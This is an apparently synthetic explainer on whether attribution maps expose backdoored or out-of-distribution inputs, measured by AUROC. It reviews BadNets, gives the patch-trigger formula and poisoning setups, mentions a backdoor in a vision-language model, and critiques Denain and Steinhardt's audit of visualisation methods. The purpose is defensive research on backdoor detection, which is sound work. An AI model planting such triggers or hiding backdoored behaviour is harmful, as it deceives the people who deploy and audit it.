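# Testing whether attribution maps reveal backdoored and out-of-distribution inputs, measured by AUROC

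## What attribution maps show and what AUROC measures

An attribution map gives each part of an input a number that estimates how much that part contributed to a neural network's output. For an image, the parts are pixels or small regions, and researchers usually draw the map, often called a saliency map, as a heat map over the picture. People use these maps to check whether a network's output depends on relevant parts of the input. The maps might also reveal abnormal inputs, because if a network responds to something unusual in an input, the map of that input should look unusual too. To test this, a researcher collects normal and abnormal inputs, reduces each input's map to one number, and measures how well that number separates the two groups, usually with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

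Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to find and classify US traffic signs. They added copies of the training images with a small yellow square near the bottom of the sign, and labelled the stop signs among these copies as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images, the network's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

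In the map of that photograph for the answer "speed limit", the largest values should fall on the Post-it, since the same network gets most stop signs right when there is no note on them. Some weight may stay on the rest of the sign, because the network still has to find a sign at all. For a second network trained on clean data, the map of the same photograph should highlight the octagon and the lettering, with little weight on the note. The evidence that something is wrong is the difference between the two maps, because a bright spot on a sign is not strange in itself.

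### Triggers, spurious cues and out-of-distribution inputs

The yellow square is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor: a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Some authors say trojan instead. For a patch like the Post-it, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, give a rule for the triggered image $\tilde{x}$ that amounts to

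$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = m_{ij}\,v_{ij} + (1 - m_{ij})\,x_{ij}$$

where $x$ is the original image, $v$ the trigger pattern and $m$ a mask that is 1 at the pixels to overwrite and 0 everywhere else. An attack has to meet two goals. Accuracy on clean images must stay close to that of a normal model, or the buyer would reject the network. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images from other classes that receive the attacker's label, must be high. Not every trigger is a patch. Guo and colleagues also describe attacks that blend a faint pattern into the image or warp the picture slightly, and a warp over the whole image gives a map no compact place to point to.

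A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in training but has no real connection with it. In one experiment in *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) printed the number of the correct class in the corner of some training images, so that a network could learn to classify by the number instead of the picture. Spurious cues usually get into the data by accident and affect how the network classifies ordinary training images, while a backdoor trigger stays hidden until the attacker uses it.

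An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as a photograph of a kitchen given to a traffic-sign classifier. OOD inputs differ from triggered inputs in a way that greatly affects what a map can reveal. In their backdoored traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active if and only if the trigger was in the image. The trigger activates a planted rule that has a location in the network and is absent from a normally trained one. The kitchen photograph may activate no special rule. A plain classifier must still return one of its labels, and it does so from whatever edges and colours resemble a sign. Normally trained networks have no rule for kitchens either, so the comparison with them that exposes the Post-it trigger provides much less evidence here.

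The literature uses "out-of-distribution" loosely. Denain and Steinhardt, for instance, count images with a trigger as out-of-distribution. This is fair relative to clean data, but the backdoored network was trained on many such images, so they are not out-of-distribution for it.

### How each method computes its map

Let $S_c(x)$ be a network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, before the final softmax step turns scores into probabilities.

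The plain gradient measures how fast this score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify it by way of a linear model, in which the weight of a pixel is its importance. Close to a given image $x_0$, a deep network behaves roughly like such a model:

$$S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

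The map gives each pixel the largest absolute value of $w$ over its colour channels, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network. It measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, but a pixel can matter a lot even when this sensitivity is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at $x=2$ is zero because the function is flat there. A trigger that drives the network into a similar flat region could show up only faintly on the gradient map, or not at all.

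Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient back through a ReLU unit only where the unit's input was positive on the way forward. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, add a second condition, that the gradient arriving from above be positive as well:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[a^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

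Here $a^l$ is the input to the ReLU and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal from the layer above. The extra condition removes the influence of neurons that would lower the output under study. The resulting maps are cleaner, but they are no longer true gradients. They also tend not to depend on the class they are supposed to explain. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that for a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map and the "dog" map look nearly the same. If that carries over to the stop sign, the maps for "stop" and "speed limit" would be hard to tell apart, and the Post-it could stand out just because it has sharp edges.

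Integrated Gradients is the answer of Sundararajan and colleagues to the plateau problem. It compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions of all pixels sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's output for the image and for the baseline. In the example above, the single input receives the full value of 1. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. Because each pixel's attribution includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel equal to the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, a solid black trigger patch therefore gets zero attribution, however strongly it affects the output.

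Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues weight each feature map by its average gradient, add the maps up, and keep only the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

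where $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. The result does depend on the class, so the cat map covers the cat and the dog map the dog. It is coarse, however. For the older networks VGG and AlexNet it has 14 by 14 cells, and on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A trigger smaller than that shows up as a blur around its position.

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product shows fine detail only in the region that matters for the class. A trigger that is absent from either map is therefore also absent from the product.

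Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square across the image and record the probability of the class at each position. The map shows how much that probability drops at each position. In one example, covering the face of a Pomeranian makes the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's top prediction becomes "tennis ball", since the dog has a ball with it. On the stop sign, occlusion comes close to a direct experiment, because covering the Post-it tests whether the network still predicts "speed limit" without it. The method requires one run of the network per position. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their Grad-CAM maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took far less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that altering pixels may produce an unnatural image, and the score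 may fall only because the image is unlike anything in the training data.

Caricatures belong to a different family, feature visualisation, whose methods synthesise an image to show what a neuron, a layer or an activation pattern responds to. Chris Olah proposed them in 2018. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the vector of activations of layer $\ell$ for image $x$, the caricature is

$$\arg\max_{x'} \langle f_\ell(x'), f_\ell(x)\rangle$$

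that is, the image $x'$ whose activations point most strongly in the same direction as those of the original. Software finds it by many small steps of optimisation, with some extra constraints to keep the picture legible. A caricature exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in the input. It assigns no number to the pixels of the original, so it can't mark a trigger in the way a heat map can, although a trigger with a strong effect on the layer might turn up in the synthetic picture.

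All of these methods are hard to evaluate. If a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the map or with the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell the two apart. A planted trigger partly solves this problem. Because the experimenter planted the trigger and can check through the attack success rate that it works, they know what a good map should respond to.

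### Model detection, input detection and trigger highlighting

"The map reveals the backdoor" can mean three things. Model detection means deciding whether a model as a whole is abnormal. Input detection means deciding which inputs make a model behave abnormally. Trigger highlighting means marking the trigger's pixels or words within one input. Guo and colleagues distinguish the first two, writing $Det(\mathcal{F})$ for a detector applied to a network $\mathcal{F}$ and $Det(x)$ for one applied to an input $x$. Denain and Steinhardt call input detection "localisation", which invites confusion because Selvaraju and colleagues, like most computer vision researchers, use that word for locating an object within an image.

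Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) illustrates this with a backdoor in Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text. For input detection, a detector that works on the model's internal activations flagged all 500 prompts with the trigger and 2.6% of the prompts without it. For trigger highlighting, an attribution method then ranked the trigger word first among the words of the prompt in 499 of the 500 cases. Model detection remained open despite these nearly perfect results, since the paper warns that an alert does not by itself prove that the model contains such a backdoor.

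An AUROC can measure performance on any of these tasks, depending on what the scored items are. If each item is a whole model, either clean or backdoored, the AUROC measures model detection. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports this kind of AUROC, with 0.973 for its own method against 0.495 and 0.687 for two others. If each item is a pixel labeled "trigger" or "not trigger", the AUROC measures highlighting. If each item is an image, scored from its attribution map, the AUROC measures only input detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a typical test set for input detection. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it compares 5,000 clean images with 4,500 triggered versions. The triggered set leaves out the backdoor's target class, because a triggered image from that class would get its correct label anyway.

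Image-level AUROC can be high even if the maps never mark the trigger, because triggered images only have to score higher than clean ones, whatever the reason. AUROC can also be low even if every map marks the trigger, because the mark may not affect the score, which could be the map's average brightness, for example.

### From a moving cut-off to a single number

Suppose that each image now has an anomaly score, one number that should be higher when its map looks more abnormal. Five normal images have scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6. Five abnormal ones have 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.4. To make decisions, a user picks a cut-off and flags every image that reaches it. The true-positive rate is the share of abnormal images that the cut-off flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal images that it flags. Lowering the cut-off step by step gives this table:

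| Cut-off | Abnormal images at or above it | Normal images at or above it | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for all these cut-offs, starting from the point (0, 0), where the cut-off is so high that it flags nothing. AUROC is the area under that curve. Here the area consists of five vertical strips, each 0.2 wide, with average heights of 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and it comes to 0.82. (The 0.9 comes from the tie at 1.1, where both rates rise at once and the curve slants from 0.8 up to 1.0.)

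There is an easier way to the same number, with no curve at all. AUROC equals the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. For abnormal scores $a_1,\dots,a_p$ and normal scores $b_1,\dots,b_q$,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{pq}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_i > b_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = b_j]\Big)$$

The example has 25 pairs of one abnormal and one normal score. The abnormal score 1.1 is higher than 0.9 and 1.0 and ties with the normal 1.1, which counts as half, so it adds 2.5. The scores 1.3 and 1.5 are higher than all the normal scores except 1.6, so they add 4 each. The scores 1.8 and 2.4 are higher than all five, so they add 5 each. The total is 2.5 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20.5, and the AUROC is 20.5/25 = 0.82.

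With many images it is quicker to rank all the scores together from lowest to highest, giving tied scores their average rank. If $R$ is the sum of the ranks of the abnormal images, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{R - p(p+1)/2}{pq}$$

The abnormal images in the example have ranks 3.5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which sum to 35.5. Subtracting 15 leaves 20.5, as before. The rank formula uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change the AUROC.

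An AUROC of 1.0 means that every abnormal image scores above every normal one, so some cut-off separates the test images without error, although the AUROC does not specify that cut-off. A score unrelated to abnormality gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but a score that is related to it can also give 0.5. If two normal images score 1.0 and 1.1 and two abnormal ones score 0.2 and 2.0, the abnormal image scores higher in two of the four pairs and the AUROC is 0.5, even though both abnormal scores lie well outside the normal range. Map scores may well behave like this, since an abnormal map can be either too concentrated or too diffuse. Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so an AUROC of 0.82 does not mean 82% accuracy. In the ten-image example, a cut-off of 1.8 classifies seven images correctly and a cut-off of 1.3 classifies eight.

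Values below 0.5 mean that abnormal items tend to score lower than normal ones. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so the example would drop from 0.82 to 0.18 without losing any information. Denain and Steinhardt got 0.28 for one kind of caricature and could see no reason for it. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), where the scored items are again whole models, gives AUROCs for a method called MIA that run from 0.91 in one setting down to 0.40 and 0.00 in others. The paper rightly concludes that the method's signal is unreliable. The signal is strong in the 0.00 setting, where practically every backdoored model scored below every clean one, but its direction changes from one attack to the next, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't know which way to read the score. A tester also has to fix the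 direction before looking at the labels, because flipping the sign whenever the result falls below 0.5 guarantees a reported value of at least 0.5, even for a score that is pure noise.

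## A complete test step by step: the 2022 audit of five visualisation methods

Denain and Steinhardt tested four kinds of attribution map (guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM) and caricatures. They assembled normal and faulty networks and computed maps for all of them. They scored each network's map by its distance from the maps that normally trained networks give for the same image, so a higher score means a greater distance. They then used these distances to tell which networks were faulty (model detection) and which images brought out a fault (input detection).

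### Twelve normal networks and 24 faulty ones

Every network in the audit is a version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, and learned from some form of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve are reference models. They share all their training settings and differ only in the random seed, which determines chance matters such as the initial weights. Their maps define what a normal map looks like. The other 24 networks come from seven families:

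| Family | Networks | What differs in training | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 3 | Random noise on the images | Falls to 0.40 or lower |
| Adversarial training | 6 | Images altered to fool the network | Noticeable drop for most |
| Shape bias | 1 | Restyled images in which texture is a poor guide to the class | Falls to 0.60 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | Class number printed at the bottom right of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of images | Large drop at 100%, very little below that |
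| Backdoor | 6 | Trigger planted in part of the data | Drop of at most 0.01 on clean images; near zero accuracy on triggered ones |
| Missing class | 3 | No images of one class | Almost none overall; zero accuracy on that class |
| Blurred faces | 1 | All faces blurred | Drop below 0.01 overall; much larger for some classes |

Denain and Steinhardt call smoothing, adversarial training and shape bias "stark" faults because they lower accuracy on ordinary images. They call the remaining four "subtle", but that label doesn't fit the network that saw a class number on every training image very well, since its accuracy on ordinary images also drops a lot.

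They drew two of the missing classes, "academic gown" and "backpack", at random from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They drew the third, "Welsh springer spaniel", from the dog classes only, because ImageNet has so many kinds of dog that they expected the loss of one to be harder to notice.

Each attribution map explains the class that its own network predicts. For a stop sign with a trigger on it, the backdoored network's map explains "speed limit", while the reference maps explain "stop". Two maps can therefore differ because the networks respond to different parts of the image, or only because they predict different classes.

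Each caricature is made for a chosen layer and takes 512 steps of optimisation. To save computing time, the researchers used seven layers from different parts of the network. They label most layers by stage, block and convolution, so layer (4,2,3) is in the fourth and last stage, close to the output, and layer (2,2,1) is much earlier.

### The anomaly score

Take one image. The network under test gives a map $z$ and the $n = 12$ reference models give maps $z_1, \dots, z_n$. If $d$ is a distance between two maps, the anomaly score is

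$$A = \frac{\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(z, z_i)}{\dfrac{2}{n(n-1)}\displaystyle\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The numerator is the mean of the 12 distances from the tested map to each reference map. The denominator is the mean of the 66 distances between pairs of reference maps. If the tested map is on average 0.33 from the reference maps, and they are on average 0.22 from one another, the score is 0.33/0.22 = 1.5. A score near 1 means that the tested map is about as far from the reference maps as a map from another random seed would be.

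The division corrects for images on which even normal networks produce different maps. On a cluttered photograph, the reference maps might be 0.40 apart, and a tested map at a distance of 0.44 would then score only 1.1, although 0.44 is more than the 0.33 of the previous example. For the stop sign with the Post-it, however, the reference maps should be close together, so the denominator is small and the backdoored network's map gets a high score.

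Denain and Steinhardt use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) as the distance $d$. LPIPS feeds two pictures to a trained image network, compares the activations they cause at corresponding positions, and adds up the differences, with weights fitted to human judgements of which pictures look alike. A pixel-by-pixel distance would treat a slight shift of every edge as a large change, although people would hardly see it. Denain and Steinhardt chose LPIPS because Richard Zhang and colleagues found in 2018 that it agrees well with human perception. The main results use AlexNet as the network inside LPIPS, and the appendix repeats them with VGG and SqueezeNet.

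LPIPS treats a map as a picture, so the anomaly score measures how different the map would look to a person. That suits a test of visualisations. But the distance is not directly related to the amount of attribution on the trigger, and LPIPS is based on people's judgements of photographs, not heat maps.

### Which networks do the maps flag?

For model detection, the researchers averaged a network's anomaly scores over 50 images drawn at random from the ImageNet test set. A method detects a faulty network if this average is higher than the averages of all 12 normal networks. A thirteenth normal network would meet this criterion by chance about once in 13 tries, so a single detection is weak evidence. The table gives the number of networks each method detected.

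| Method | Stark faults (of 10) | Backdoor (of 6) | Spurious cue (of 4) | Blurred faces (of 1) | Missing class (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures, all seven layers averaged | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every method detects all the stark faults, except that at least one misses the weakest form of adversarial training, which changes the images very little. The methods miss most of the subtle faults, and none performs well on all of them. Caricatures detect every backdoored network but only one of the four with a spurious cue, and the results for Integrated Gradients are almost the reverse.

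Denain and Steinhardt describe these results as robust to the choice of network inside LPIPS. This is true for the stark faults. For backdoors, it is true of caricatures, which detect five or six of the six backdoored networks whichever LPIPS network is used, but not of guided backpropagation, which detects four with AlexNet, one with VGG and five with SqueezeNet. The maps are the same each time, so most of that variation comes from LPIPS.

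### Which images bring the fault out?

Input detection uses one faulty network at a time and takes five steps:

1. Collect 40 normal images, usually at random from the ImageNet validation set.
2. Collect 40 abnormal images, on which the faulty network behaves differently from a normal one.
3. Compute the map of each image with the faulty network and with all 12 reference models.
4. Compute the anomaly score of each of the 80 images.
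5. Compute the AUROC from the 1,600 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image.

The abnormal images depend on the fault. For a backdoor, they are validation images with the trigger added. For a spurious cue, they are validation images with a class number printed on them. For a missing class, they are photographs of that class, which the researchers removed from the normal set. For the network trained on blurred faces, they are photographs of harmonicas that also contain a face. People usually hold a harmonica to their mouth, so blurring the face hides the instrument too, and this class lost more accuracy than any other. The researchers left out the stark faults because these change a network's behaviour on every image, leaving no normal images for comparison.

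The results are below, with the six backdoored networks combined into a range.

| Method | Six backdoors | Missing: spaniel | Missing: gown | Missing: backpack | Cue on 10% | Cue on 30% | Cue on 50% | Cue on 100% | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94–0.99 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
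| Grad-CAM | 0.95–0.99 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.96–1.00 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Caricature (2,2,1) | 0.37–0.52 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Caricature (3,0,3) | 0.47–0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Caricature (3,2,2) | 0.50–0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
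| Caricature (3,3) | 0.51–0.71 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Caricature (3,4,3) | 0.52–0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Caricature (4,0,3) | 0.48–0.80 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Caricature (4,2,3) | 0.69–0.93 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Denain and Steinhardt treat AUROC values above 0.7 as acceptable. They treat values from 0.4 to 0.6 as indistinguishable from chance, and give that range as the 95% interval for a test of this size. By their count, 31% of all values exceed 0.7 and 54% lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

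These totals are a poor measure of attribution maps, because seven of the eleven rows are layers of the same caricature method. Of the 56 values for attribution maps, 36 exceed 0.7 and 15 are in the chance range, between 0.4 and 0.6. Of the 98 for caricatures, only 13 exceed 0.7 and 67 are in the chance range. The paper also states that attribution methods have "near-random performance for the majority of anomalies", but its table contradicts this. All four attribution methods score in the chance range for only one network, the one trained without backpacks.

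#### Backdoors

Attribution maps separate triggered from clean images almost perfectly, with all 24 AUROC values between 0.94 and 1.00. The paper's text gives the minimum as 0.95, but Integrated Gradients scores 0.94 on one backdoored network. When LPIPS uses VGG, Integrated Gradients falls to 0.83 on that network, while the other three attribution methods stay at 0.92 or higher on all six networks. When LPIPS uses SqueezeNet, the lowest value is 0.95.

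The change of label is apparently not enough to produce these numbers by itself. The backdoored network's map explains the attacker's class while the reference maps explain the real one, but the missing-class networks have a similar mismatch. A network trained without backpacks never predicts "backpack", so on photographs of backpacks its map also explains a different class from most of the reference maps. Yet the attribution methods only reach an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.59 on these networks. This is probably because a trigger also moves the highlighted area to another part of the image, whereas a network that mistakes a backpack for some other bag probably still responds to the bag.

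Caricatures do much worse. Their AUROC exceeds 0.8 for most of the backdoors only at layer (4,2,3), near the output, and is at chance in the earliest layers. This fits how a backdoor works, because the trigger must change the predicted class by the end of the network but may leave only slight traces earlier.

The audit's finding on backdoors reversed between versions of the paper. In the June 2022 abstract, Denain and Steinhardt gave images with a backdoor trigger as their example of inputs that the methods "generally fail to distinguish". In the May 2023 revision, they replaced this example with images containing a spurious cue. They don't explain the change in either abstract. They also released their data twice. The files of images and results changed between the two releases, but the file that must hold the network weights, judging by its size, stayed identical. So they seem to have redone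 the images and the scoring with the same networks.

#### Missing classes

Only 2 of the 33 values exceed 0.7, both for the spaniel network: 0.81 for Grad-CAM and 0.74 for Guided Grad-CAM. These results are hardly independent, since Guided Grad-CAM includes the Grad-CAM map. They are also surprising, because the researchers chose the spaniel class expecting its absence to be hard to notice.

All 40 abnormal images show spaniels, while the 40 normal ones show a variety of subjects, so the score may partly reflect how well the method separates dogs from other subjects. The audit has no control for this, such as the AUROC of a normal network on the same 80 images.

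#### Spurious cues

When the class number appears on 10%, 30% or 50% of the training images, guided backpropagation reaches an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80 and Integrated Gradients 0.77 to 0.85, but Grad-CAM stays between 0.53 and 0.55. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that attribution maps do well on backdoors because they are made to highlight regions of an image. They note that this should help just as much with a number in the corner, and they cannot explain why it doesn't.

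They were also surprised that the values don't rise with the share of numbered images, and that Integrated Gradients drops to 0.42 (0.35 with SqueezeNet) when every training image had a number. One possible reason is that the "normal" images are unfamiliar to this network, which never saw a photograph without a number during training and classifies such photographs poorly. If its maps are strange on both sets of images, the AUROC should be near 0.5, and it can drop below that if the maps are stranger without the number than with it. This is consistent with the model-detection results, where Integrated Gradients detected all four cue networks from ordinary test images.

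#### Blurred faces

All four attribution methods pass here, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.87. But this is a single network, and its abnormal images are all photographs of harmonicas, so the doubt about the spaniels applies to them too. Caricatures score between 0.28 and 0.82 on the same images, depending on the layer. The puzzling 0.28 falls to 0.24 when the distance is computed with SqueezeNet instead of AlexNet, so the low score is probably not specific to AlexNet. Something about these photographs may make the faulty network's early-layer caricatures unusually similar to the normal ones.

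The appendix is meant to confirm the results for missing classes, cues and faces with VGG, but those numbers are unusable because every value outside the backdoor columns is a multiple of 11, such as 44, 55 or 66. The first digit of each percentage seems to have replaced the second, so 69 would become 66. The backdoor columns contain ordinary values, as does the whole SqueezeNet table, which agrees closely with the main results.

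### Why a method can pass one test and fail the other

Integrated Gradients detects one of the six backdoored networks, but its maps separate triggered images from clean ones almost without error for all six. These results are consistent because the 50 images used for model detection contain no triggers, so a faithful map of them should look normal.

Model detection compares networks by their average score on ordinary images. Input detection compares images within one network, so a shift that affects all images equally doesn't change its result. Suppose the normal networks' averages all lie between 0.9 and 1.1. A network that scores 1.3 on every image, with or without a trigger, is easy to detect, but its AUROC for input detection is 0.5. Model detection misses a network that scores 1.0 on every clean image and 2.0 on every triggered one, but that network's AUROC for input detection is 1.0.

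The caricatures come close to both cases. Those from layer (3,2,2) detect five of the six backdoored networks, but their AUROCs for triggered images are 0.50 to 0.56. Those from layer (4,2,3) detect none of the six networks, but their AUROCs for triggered images are 0.69 to 0.93. VGG and SqueezeNet show much the same pattern. Training on poisoned data seems to slightly change how the middle layers respond to all images, and to change how the layers near the output respond only to images with the trigger.

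Attribution maps that look normal on ordinary images are therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, even when the method would produce clearly different maps for images containing the trigger.

### Are the tests as easy as the authors claim?

Denain and Steinhardt say they designed both tests to be easy. They therefore consider a failure strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough to the fault, but think a pass proves little. They give three reasons.

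The audit's reference set is narrow because its normal networks differ only in their seed. Such networks are very similar, and earlier work that the audit cites puts the standard deviation of their ImageNet accuracy at about 0.001. Even a small deviation should therefore stand out. In practice, normal networks also differ in architecture and training settings, and a harmless difference could easily look like a fault.

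Heavy poisoning is another reason for caution about the backdoor results. In half of the six backdoored networks, the trigger was in 30% to 50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would use. If the maps worked only because of this, the other three networks should have clearly lower AUROCs, but in the table no attribution method falls below 0.94 on any of the six. The heavy poisoning also makes the failures in model detection look worse, because Integrated Gradients missed five of the six networks, including at least two of the heavily poisoned ones.

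The last reason is that the tester already has the abnormal images. A real defender would have to think of the inputs on which a network might fail, or wait for them to turn up. The audit tests only whether a score can recognise such inputs in a set where half the images are abnormal.

All three reasons support the claim that a pass proves little, but the claim about failures is weaker, especially for model detection. The 50 test images come from 1,000 classes, so the chance that at least one shows a given missing class is about 5%. To detect the network trained without backpacks, a method would have to find side effects of the missing class on pictures of other things, and such effects may barely exist. Elsewhere in the paper, Denain and Steinhardt infer from caricatures' failure to detect a missing class that leaving one out has only a minor effect on the features a network learns. If so,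 the failure is no evidence against caricatures. The zero in the table can't show both that the fault is tiny and that the method is too insensitive to detect it without a separate measurement of the fault's size.

Failures in input detection carry more weight, because there the network's behaviour on the abnormal images is certainly different. The network trained without backpacks gets every backpack wrong. Even so, the test combines a map, LPIPS and a comparison with reference models, so a failure doesn't show which part is at fault. The network may respond to the right object but assign it the wrong label, in which case the map could be correct and no distance between maps would reveal the error. Or the map may contain a difference that LPIPS misses. Trying three networks inside LPIPS doesn't rule this out, since all three versions compare maps in the same basic way. It is safe to conclude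 that this score does not pick out photographs of a missing class, so it would not work as an alarm for them.

The need for reference models is the largest obstacle to using the test outside the laboratory. Someone who downloads a single network usually has no clean copies with the same architecture and training data. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge this, and add that a large new model will differ from older ones in many harmless ways, so its distance from them would be of little interest. They propose looking for deviations from a specification of what the model should do, but leave open how to write one for an attribution map. Someone who does have clean copies can more simply compare their predicted labels with those of the suspect network. The labels should disagree on most triggered images, and Denain and Steinhardt don't report whether the maps add anything to this check.

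## Choosing the test images and the controls

An AUROC compares two groups of images, and any difference between the groups can affect it. For example, the audit's high value for the missing spaniel class may come from the images showing dogs rather than from the class being missing. An AUROC is easy to interpret only if the fault takes effect on the abnormal images and the two groups are otherwise alike. Few test sets meet both conditions, so a test also needs controls.

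### Checking that the fault works

The first check needs no maps. The tester runs the backdoored network and a clean one on the same images, with and without the trigger, and compares the labels with these:

| | Image without trigger | Same image with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network | Correct label | Correct label |
| Backdoored network | Correct label | Attacker's label |

The attack success rate measures the bottom right cell. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a close relative for spurious cues. Let $f(x)$ be the label that a network gives image $x$, let $x^{+}$ be the same image with the cue, and let $j$ be the class that the cue accompanied in training. Their spurious score is

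$$P\big[f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

The condition leaves out images that the network would assign to $j$ anyway. A network counts as reliant on the cue if its score is above 0.85. It counts as normal only if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three cues in the study: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

That second threshold covers the top right cell, which is easy to take for granted. *When the World Lies* (2026) plants backdoors in world models, networks that predict how an environment will develop so that a controller can choose its actions. As a control, the paper applies the same triggers to repaired, clean models, where they make little difference on most tasks. On a task called Reacher, however, the trigger disturbs the clean model even without a backdoor, as performance falls from 81% to 52% although the actions do not move towards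 the attacker's target.

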